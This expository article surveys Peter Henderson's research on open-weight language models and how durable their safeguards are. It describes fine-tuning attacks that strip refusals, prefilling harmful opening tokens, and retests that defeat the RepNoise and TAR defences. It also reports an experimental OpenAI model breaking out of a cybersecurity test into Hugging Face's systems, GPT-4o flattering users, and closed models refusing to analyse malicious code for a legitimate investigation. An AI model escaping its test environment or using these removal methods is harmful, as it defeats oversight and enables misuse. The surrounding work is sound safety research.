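# Peter Henderson on open-weight models and the durability of safeguards

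## Henderson's two lines of work and where the views are recorded

Peter Henderson is a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton University who works on AI safety and the law that applies to AI. He is an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Science and the School of Public and International Affairs, and Princeton also lists an appointment in its Center for Information Technology Policy. He earned a law degree and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and now runs the POLARIS Lab, a Princeton research group. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University lists among his writings an argument for legal protection for researchers who test AI models for flaws.

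Two lines of Henderson's work bear on whether AI companies should publish their models for anyone to download. He and his collaborators showed that a small amount of extra training removes the protections a company has built into a model. He also co-authored papers on what society gains when companies publish their models.

The question has become more urgent as downloadable models have improved. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable downloadable models are now Chinese. He cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading ones are only four to seven months behind the best restricted models in cyber capabilities.

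### What changes when a stranger downloads a model

A company that trains a language model can teach it to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for help making a bioweapon. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, the model is closed, and users can reach it only through the company's service. The model is open-weight if the company posts the weights on the internet, where anyone can download them, run them and alter them.

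A company that publishes a model's weights does not have to publish anything else. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) count a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other people adapt to particular tasks) as open even if the developer keeps the training data and code private and attaches conditions to its use. "Open source", the common shorthand for such models, is therefore imprecise.

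A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. In the example, the company has trained the model to refuse such requests, and this behavior is stored in the weights. It has probably also added filters, which are separate programs that check each question and answer and block the harmful ones. The stranger can run the model without these filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think filters are still worth releasing alongside a model, but say that such a user can trivially disable them.

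A downloaded model still has its trained tendency to refuse, but whoever downloads it can remove that tendency by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller dataset, or by deleting some of the weights. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically hope only to make removal onerous. Researchers pursuing that goal speak of durable safeguards. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder.

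With a closed model, the company could log requests, check who its customers are and cut off an account. It can do none of this if the stranger runs the download on a home computer. If people run the model through a specialised hosting service, the company may be able to arrange some monitoring with the host, which knows which models its customers are using. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that such terms are difficult to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore.

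The company also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. A developer can ask websites to stop distributing the weights, which makes the model harder to find, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on.

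Many companies offer a third arrangement, between these two, by selling access to a fine-tuning API, which lets customers fine-tune a closed model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered model through the company's service. The company can still monitor the model and switch it off, but a customer can now change the behaviour that the company trained in. Much of Henderson's argument about open and closed models starts from that fact.

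The stranger in this example need not be a criminal. Kapoor and colleagues attribute both the benefits and the risks of open models to the developer's loss of control. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient data to the developer. A scientist can inspect the weights and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which is impossible with a closed model once the company has retired it. Some research requires a model without safeguards. For example, Kapoor and colleagues say that most closed models would have blocked a study that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech.

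In a more recent case, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hall reported that September in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Their safeguards hindered the investigation by making them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

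### The apparent conflict

In the policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) reported that ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to break the safeguards of a leading commercial model. Many people would conclude that a company that cannot build in lasting refusals should not release the weights. Henderson and colleagues note that policymakers had already considered export controls and other restrictions on open releases, partly for safety reasons. Yet a month after the brief appeared, Henderson signed the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who credit open models with spreading decision-making power, speeding up science and weakening a few large firms' hold on the market.

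The two lines of work address different questions, so they do not strictly contradict each other. The fine-tuning experiments measure how well a safeguard holds up under attack. The case for openness weighs the benefits of release against marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible.

Someone can accept every experimental result showing that safeguards are weak and still favour open release, because the argument for a ban needs two further premises. The first is that keeping the weights private would protect the public much better, which Henderson and colleagues deny for closed models that customers can fine-tune. The second is that a model stripped of its safeguards would help a wrongdoer substantially more than a search engine or a library would. Kapoor and colleagues found the research of the time too weak to settle this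 for most kinds of misuse.

Kapoor and 24 co-authors accepted the removal results as a premise when they made their case for openness. They list easy customisation as one of the defining properties of open models and say outright that it lets users fine-tune the safeguards away. They add that closed models have a similar problem when customers can fine-tune them, and cite experiments by Henderson and his collaborators as evidence.

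Whether the two positions are compatible, however, depends on what models can do. Being able to remove safeguards for twenty cents hardly matters if a model without them adds little to what a wrongdoer could already do, but it might be decisive if the model could guide a novice through making a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and society's defences developed. Two years later, Casper and colleagues, with Henderson again a co-author, warn that open-weight models could soon cross critical capability thresholds.

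Qi and colleagues, with Henderson as the last of ten authors, come closest to expressing both views together. They open their conclusion by calling open-weight models "critical" to developing safe and beneficial AI, because academics and the public can experiment with them and build on them. They then say that durable safeguards grow more important as these models become more capable, and that the field is still a long way from having any. They do not say what a developer should do in the meantime with a model that is both dangerous and impossible to safeguard, where the two lines of work would conflict.

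### How directly each source speaks for Henderson

No known statement by Henderson combines the two lines of work into one developed position. Any account of his overall view has to be pieced together from documents he wrote with different people and in different roles, some of which are much better evidence of what he thinks than others.

Henderson is the sole author of one text on the question, *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), a short article for the website of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In it he explains two joint papers to a general audience. One contains the fine-tuning experiments, and the other describes an early attempt at a "self-destructing model", trained so that anyone who tries to repurpose it for a harmful task gains little over starting from scratch. He asks policymakers and researchers to look at how a company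 deploys its model rather than treat openness as a yes-or-no matter. The article is good evidence of how Henderson himself frames the problem, though he says next to nothing in it about the benefits of openness.

The January 2024 policy brief, which lists Henderson first among seven authors, is the fullest direct statement on policy. It recommends, among other things, that governments focus more on how people use models downstream than on whether a model is open or closed. The brief is a little dated, since Henderson was still finishing his doctorate at Stanford and the experiments behind it used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, two models from 2023.

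On the technical side, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the December 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, carries comparable weight. Henderson is one of its four contact authors and is listed last, a place that in computer science usually goes to the senior researcher who supervised the work. In the abstract of the conference version, the team cautions against over-reliance on the durable safeguards then available. The remarks in favour of open-weight models need more care because they are a sentence or two at the end of a long paper about something else.

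A later and less formal source is *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that Henderson wrote with Kylie Zhang, a master's student. It is a shortened version of a piece on The AI Law & Public Policy blog, where Henderson also publishes shorter comments. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 may already forbid the release of some very capable models. This American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a student working from public sources. They worry most about open models, because a developer who publishes weights containing such information can never take them back. But they also ask whether restricting information is the right tool at all if ordinary people will soon have models that can work out the same secrets, and they suggest that governance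 might concentrate on later points of intervention. Because the post has only two authors, it is stronger evidence of Henderson's thinking than any of the large collaborations. Its subject is nuclear information, though, and it would be a stretch to read it as his verdict on open models in general.

The two large collaborations are the weakest evidence of Henderson's own views. He is one of 25 authors on the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, and one of 22 on the 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues. The only other people on both papers are Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre. Being a co-author shows that he could accept each paper as a whole, but not that he wrote, or would defend, any given sentence in it.

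Henderson's scepticism about safeguards is much better documented than his support for open release, because he led or supervised the work on weak safeguards, while the detailed case for the benefits of openness comes almost entirely from a paper on which he was one of many authors.

Henderson has said little about open-weight models in informal writing. He posts on X as @PeterHndrsn and also on Bluesky, where his posts from the second half of 2025 deal mostly with copyright suits, court filings that cite cases an AI made up, and new research. In one from September, Henderson (2025) asks whether open-weight models are "getting a fair shake" in evaluations, since testers often compare a bare model with a complete commercial system. This complaint about measurement leaves open whether companies should release their weights. His current research plans do not centre on that question either. The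 projects he offers to junior researchers through MATS, a mentoring programme, concern rules for AI agents, agents that explore safely over long periods, and the unevenness of what models can do.

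## Why safeguards built into a model are easily removed

### The 2023 fine-tuning experiments

The twenty-cent result in Henderson's policy brief comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), which Henderson co-supervised with Prateek Mittal of Princeton. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and compared how often each complied with harmful requests before and after. They wrote 330 test requests covering eleven categories of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that received a 5.

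The researchers tried three kinds of training data: openly harmful questions with harmful answers, ten conversations that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to put obedience first, and ordinary public datasets (Alpaca and Dolly) that a business might use to make a model more helpful.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
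| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the team gave the models different standing instructions with each dataset. As far as they could tell, the attacks did not trigger OpenAI's checks on uploaded training data. The team told OpenAI about the results before publishing, so the company may have tightened those checks since.

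The harmless datasets did less damage, but the people who use them have no reason to expect any. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that turns a safe model into a tutor for high-school students and doesn't think to test it again. Adding 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful examples in the training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can require the refusal examples, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out.

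Both developers had put great effort into safety training, but fine-tuning Llama on ten examples, with five updates to its weights, undid much of it. Qi and colleagues inferred that such training makes only "relatively surface-level changes to the model". If so, fine-tuning mostly exposes behaviour that the model learned from its original training data and that the refusals had hidden. The 2023 experiments fit this explanation but did not test it directly.

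### Refusals in the first few words

The next year, a partly overlapping team with Henderson as last author argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that opens with a refusal will usually carry on refusing.

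"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that when Llama-2-7B-Chat was given harmful requests, 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. Forcing its replies to start with the five words "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that rate to 2.1%.

For a more direct measurement, they took harmful answers and compared the safety-trained model with its base version at every position. At position *k*, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the request *x* and the part of the answer already written, *y* up to *k*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

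$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{aligned}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{base}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The measured difference between the safety-trained model and the version without safety training is zero where the two agree exactly. In both the Llama and the Gemma models (Gemma is Google's open-weight family), the difference was much larger over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, so deep into the answer the safety-trained model behaved much like the one without safety training.

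A little arithmetic explains why this passes ordinary safety tests. The probability of a whole harmful answer *h* is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful answer unlikely just by making its opening words unlikely, even if the model would almost certainly continue the answer once it had begun. The safeguard then fails when anything gets the model past those words. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the opening tokens most, and six updates raised the model's harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

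Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how models are trained. People who write example refusals for training do not write ones that start helping and then stop. A model that has learned to open with a refusal also rarely begins a harmful answer during training, so it is rarely penalised for what would follow.

Their first remedy was to write 256 replies that begin harmfully, then switch to a refusal. They then trained the model further on these replies, along with harmless material to preserve its usefulness. Given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the retrained model continued it only 2.8% of the time. Its score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. It was still vulnerable to deliberate harmful fine-tuning, though less so in several cases.

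The second remedy is a fine-tuning rule that weakens the training signal on the first five tokens once their probabilities drift too far from the original model's. With this rule, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's harmfulness rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it, and the model still learned most harmless tasks about as well. The team offered the rule to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. It cannot protect an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune without it.

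Developers can train a model's refusals to extend past the opening words of a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as a standard method, and the gain held between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. This helps against attacks on the opening words, but it does not show that the refusals would survive an attacker who retrains the model.

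### Henderson's own attempt at a durable safeguard

Henderson had taken on that harder problem before either of these studies, with the self-destructing model he later described in his HAI article. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) assumed that attackers would eventually get hold of the weights, so the weights themselves had to resist misuse. They also had a political reason. They warned that regulators might restrict access if people regularly adapted open models for harmful purposes, and they hoped a technical safeguard would ease the conflict between openness and safety.

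To measure how much an attacker gains over starting from scratch, suppose that the attacker has *n* examples of a harmful task and can try a range of fine-tuning methods *f*. The help that the released weights θ provide is

$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

where *M* is performance on the harmful task, *D* with subscript *n* is the attacker's data, and θ with superscript *r* is a set of random weights. An ideal self-destructing model scores zero or less.

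To get there, the training program plays both sides. In each round a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for *K* steps. The program then works out how the original weights should have differed for that attack to go badly, and adjusts them, while also training the model on the task it is supposed to keep. It minimises

$$L_{permitted}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} L_{harmful}(\theta_k)$$

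where *L* is the model's error and θ with subscript *k* is the weights after *k* steps of the simulated attack. Because of the minus sign, the program gains when the attacker's error is high. The team called the method meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC.

They tested it on short professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify the person's gender, which stood in for a government's use of AI to sort people by identity. They first replaced every pronoun with "they", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn from ten examples to identify gender. The attacker got 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings.

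The blocked model was almost no better than random weights for identifying gender, however much data the attacker had, but it could still identify professions. An older method with no simulated attacker gave no protection. Training against simulated attacks of 16 steps was enough for the model to resist real attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

This demonstration used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a single pair of tasks. The developer also has to know the harmful task in advance and collect data for it, which is much harder when harmful uses range from fraud to bioweapons. Henderson and colleagues warned against overconfidence in the method and expected attackers to find ways around it.

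### Retesting RepNoise and TAR

By 2024 other researchers were reporting durable safeguards for much larger models. Domenic Rosati and colleagues had developed RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. They reported that the treated model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR first suppresses weapons-related knowledge and then, like MLAC, trains the model against simulated attacks. The researchers reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and concluded that progress on the problem was "tractable". They thanked Henderson and several of his collaborators for discussions.

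In the durability paper, Qi and colleagues retested both defences on the models the developers had released, using only the kind of attack that each defence's developers said it could resist. For RepNoise, they first kept the original code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the shuffling). The published results fell within the range they found. But at two of the three learning rates, which set how large each update is, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

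They tested TAR with multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons, where guessing scores about 25%. They reran three attacks from the original paper, which had reported that two failed completely and one partly succeeded, scoring about 45%. Over five runs, the best score for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

A single test can be badly misleading. If, for example, an attack works in one run out of five, a researcher who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence hold. An attacker needs only one success, and has an 89% chance of getting it within ten tries.

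Averages can hide a weakness in the same way. TAR's developers reported a mean over 28 attacks, of which two used LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. They had themselves found that LoRA largely broke the defence. If the other 26 attacks had left the model at 25% and those two had raised it to 60%, the average would have been 27.5%, which looks like a success even though a real attacker would use LoRA and reach 60%.

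Both defences also failed more consistently when Qi and colleagues swapped the developers' own training program for a widely used standard one. An ordinary change to the training schedule made an erratic attack on TAR dependable, apparently because TAR relied on fine-tuning being unstable at the start. They raised an early TAR model's score from about 25% to more than 45% without any training, just by putting the questions in the model's usual chat format. The developers' second version fixed that but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

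The most informative experiments used harmless training data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. TAR's score on the weapons questions largely recovered after fine-tuning on material that its developers had meant the model to keep. Neither dataset could have taught the models the harmful information, so it must still have been in their weights. These results support the 2023 inference much more strongly than the 2023 experiments did.

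Qi and colleagues leave open the possibility of durable safeguards, but they want developers to make more modest and better-defined claims about them. They compare the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so buyers know how much protection to expect. A model developer could likewise state which alterations a safeguard should survive, then test it with repeated attacks designed to defeat it. A safeguard that survives only harmless fine-tuning would still be useful, provided that its developers disclosed that limit.

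### What happens when the attacker keeps going

Those retests covered two defences. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), which Henderson did not co-write, tested six others on four open-weight models and let the attacker train for longer. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples at one of three learning rates. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

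The 72 increases varied in size, and the smallest was only 0.022. A defence called VAA kept one model, Zephyr, below 0.07 on harmfulness throughout, but the defended Zephyr was less capable even before any attack, scoring 0.425 on general ability against 0.664 for the ordinary version. In some other runs, the attack made the model less capable as well as more harmful. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed, so their individual figures are open to the objection that Qi and colleagues raised about earlier tests, though the overall pattern is harder to dismiss.

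They attribute this to the developer having to move first. The developer designs a safeguard using limited assumptions about the attacker, such as a short simulated attack, and cannot change it after release. The attacker then decides how long to train the model.

Researchers have begun to account for this in their tests. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, tracks a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning, whereas earlier evaluations measured them only at the start and end. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even this approach is too narrow, because people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources and without changing the weights.

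### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

If safeguards fail because the knowledge is still in the weights, a developer could try to keep it out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 10% of the documents, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

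The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Adding another safeguard, circuit breaking, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information could also read it without the model's help.

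The fine-tuning attacks were also inexpensive. They took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, at a cost that the Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts at roughly $200. That is a thousand times the cost of the 2023 attack, but almost anyone could still afford it. The post also notes a lack of rigorous studies of how resistance changes as models get larger.

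Henderson's own evidence on filtering is less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), on which he is tenth of thirteen authors, examined Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. The study tested whether an attacker could restore the model's missing ability to work with these viruses.

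Filtering was only partly effective. Less than one hour of fine-tuning on a single high-end chip enabled the model to predict the sequences of a viral species it had never seen about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. The fine-tuning data came from the species' close relatives, which tend to have a similar structure. Filtering worked much better across larger evolutionary distances. In one of two tests, the model improved by about 20% but still predicted the viral sequences less well than the harmless ones, and in the other it showed no significant improvement after 2,000 steps.

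Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations in viruses. The correlation between its predictions and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one chip. That is close to the score of a comparable model whose developers had not filtered its training data. A simple statistical analysis of Evo 2's internal activity reached 0.159 without fine-tuning, so the model had apparently learned some of this ability despite the filter.

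This is consistent with the result for language models. A filter can remove a document about a pathogen, but related genomes share so much structure that a model may learn a good deal about the removed ones from those that remain. Wei and colleagues tested only one filtered model, and they say its recovered abilities are still too limited for anyone to exploit easily. They object to relying on filtering as the only defence.

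## How Henderson compares the risk of open and closed models

If anyone can easily remove a model's safeguards, the case for keeping its weights private depends on how much harm an open release would add. Kapoor and colleagues, including Henderson, proposed a way to assess that added harm. Research that Henderson led or supervised suggests that closed models are less well protected than they look, and that testing open models only as released understates how dangerous an attacker could make them.

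### The six steps of a marginal-risk assessment

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst applies its six steps to one kind of misuse at a time. One of the worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other programs.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. In this case individual hackers, small groups or states could use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
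2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, as well as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Establish what defences exist. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything.
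4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The team knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. They also doubted that closed models would reliably prevent it, because legitimate security researchers make the same requests.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Language models had already improved a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to help explain malware. The team expected automation to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems.
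6. State the assumptions. The team assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. However, when they applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts make them of specific individuals, and many of those models run on a phone or laptop. The paper, which Henderson co-wrote, therefore does not show that open models in general carry little marginal risk.

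They also checked seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps, and judged the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. On bioweapons, for example, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Two studies had found that access to a language model was not significantly better than internet access for gathering the information an attack would require. Kapoor and colleagues said the incomplete studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

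### The benefits on the other side

Even a complete assessment would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They discuss the benefits separately and have reservations about most of them.

The first benefit they list is that more people get to decide how a model should behave. The developer of a closed model decides this alone, while people who build on an open model can set different limits. This benefit is hard to separate from the main risk, because anyone who can change a model's limits can also remove them.

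The benefits of open models for innovation and research have limits. Developers have adapted open models to perform better in particular languages. But the original developer usually doesn't see how people use an open model, so it misses feedback that helps closed developers improve theirs. Researchers who want to trace how a model acquired a bias need the training data as well as the weights, and developers often withhold that data.

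Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models benefit the economy by giving smaller firms something to build on. They estimate that the computing time to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. A wider choice of models would also make it less likely that one flaw affects everyone, as happened with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploited widely used processors. They did not expect open models to reduce the market power of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

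### Whether closed models are much safer

The marginal risk of an open release depends on the baseline, which can be a world with only older technology or a closed release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed release is safe, a point that connects Henderson's work on open-weight models with his work on the durability of safeguards.

In their January 2024 policy brief, Henderson and colleagues argued that removable safeguards are not enough, by themselves, to justify treating open models differently. The 2023 fine-tuning experiments had stripped the safeguards from a closed model as easily as from an open one, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers ways to fine-tune models or had announced plans to. If lawmakers restricted open releases because their safeguards could be removed, people could still remove safeguards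 in a similar way through the closed companies' own services.

Henderson and colleagues write in one passage of their brief that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models "closer" to those of open ones, and in another that customisation results in "the same risks". The experiments support only the weaker wording. They showed that safeguards stored in the weights fail in both open and closed models, but the developer of a closed model has other protections. It can reject a customer's training data, repeat the safety training after fine-tuning, filter the model's answers and close the customer's account.

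Henderson and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that screening the training data is not enough, because their obedience examples removed the safeguards without containing anything a content filter would flag. They added that more advanced attacks could defeat many of the other defences. They conceded that closed models might become easier to protect in future, but warned that customers would lose privacy if companies automatically inspected all their data.

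The argument also applies only to closed models that customers can fine-tune. The closed model in the experiments was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI sold to the public and let customers fine-tune. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The public could not use that model, let alone fine-tune it, so an open release of an equally capable model would add much more risk than the brief's comparison implies.

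Safeguards on publicly available closed models also seem to have become stronger than those on open models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tried simple ways to get around the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. These attacks worked between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and GLM-5.3 had unusually weak safeguards. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the "relatively even playing field" that Henderson and colleagues described in 2024, at least for attackers who cannot fine-tune the closed model.

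### Measuring what an attacker could make of a model

If people can alter a model after release, a test of the released version doesn't measure what an attacker could make it do. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much capability an attacker could add within a fixed computing budget. Henderson is the last of the paper's six authors.

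They studied an AI agent, a language model that works on a task over many steps by running commands and reading the results. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model. They tested it on "capture the flag" challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because the attacker can usually tell which attempts worked without consulting an expert.

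The simulated attacker could let the agent take more steps, or run it repeatedly on the same puzzle. It could have the model read the record of a failed attempt and write advice for the next one. It could also have the model redesign the agent's working procedure, or fine-tune the model on its own past successes. The researchers did not let the attacker use a stronger model or outside knowledge, because they wanted to measure the risk that came from the model itself. They cited the marginal-risk paper on this point.

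Their main measure, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the agent runs *k*₀ times on a puzzle and solves it in *c* of those runs, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{k_0-c}{k}}{\binom{k_0}{k}}$$

An agent that solves a puzzle in 3 of 12 runs has a 25% chance of success with one attempt and an 84% chance with five. The researchers average the chance for a given number of attempts over all the puzzles.

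The main result comes from 36 test puzzles in InterCode CTF, a set drawn from a competition for high-school students. The unimproved agent solved an average of 58% of them in a single attempt. With eight hours on one H100, a high-end chip, at a cost of less than $36, the attacker could raise that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%.

Most of that gain came from repeated attempts. The average number of unsolved puzzles fell from 16.2 to 6.7 over ten rounds in which the model advised itself, and to 7.3 when it simply repeated the attempt ten times. An attacker can retry freely on a local copy of a program, but not against a login page that locks the account after several failures. Where attempts are limited, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful runs helped with unseen puzzles, but the whole process took 7.1 of the eight hours.

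The puzzles were also fairly easy. In an average run, the same agent failed to solve about 194 of 200 harder puzzles from a New York University competition. The study is better evidence that fixed tests understate what an attacker can do than that this particular model was dangerous.

This way of measuring can raise an estimate of marginal risk if the attacker needs the weights to make the improvement, or needs thousands of attempts that a company would notice and stop, and can lower it if the attacker could do the same with a closed model. Four of the five methods, including the most effective, don't change the weights, so in principle a customer could use them through an ordinary paid service. The estimate also falls if the attacker could make the same improvement to an older open model. If $36 improves a model that is already available by as much as it improves a new one, the new release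 adds less risk than its improved score suggests.

Henderson argued in a September 2025 post that a fair comparison also has to be between similar things, not between bare models and complete commercial systems. A commercial system may include tools that make it more capable and filters that make it safer, neither of which is part of the underlying model.

Government testers also have to choose whether to test closed models with their safeguards on. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) switched off the system-level safeguards of American closed models when it compared them with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. This is a sensible way to compare what the models can do, but it overstates what a criminal can get from the closed ones, because the public versions have those safeguards on.

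### Cyberattacks in 2026

Later evidence has challenged the low estimate for vulnerability detection more than any other 2024 assessment. Through most of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's first public analysis of the gap, estimated it at four to seven months.

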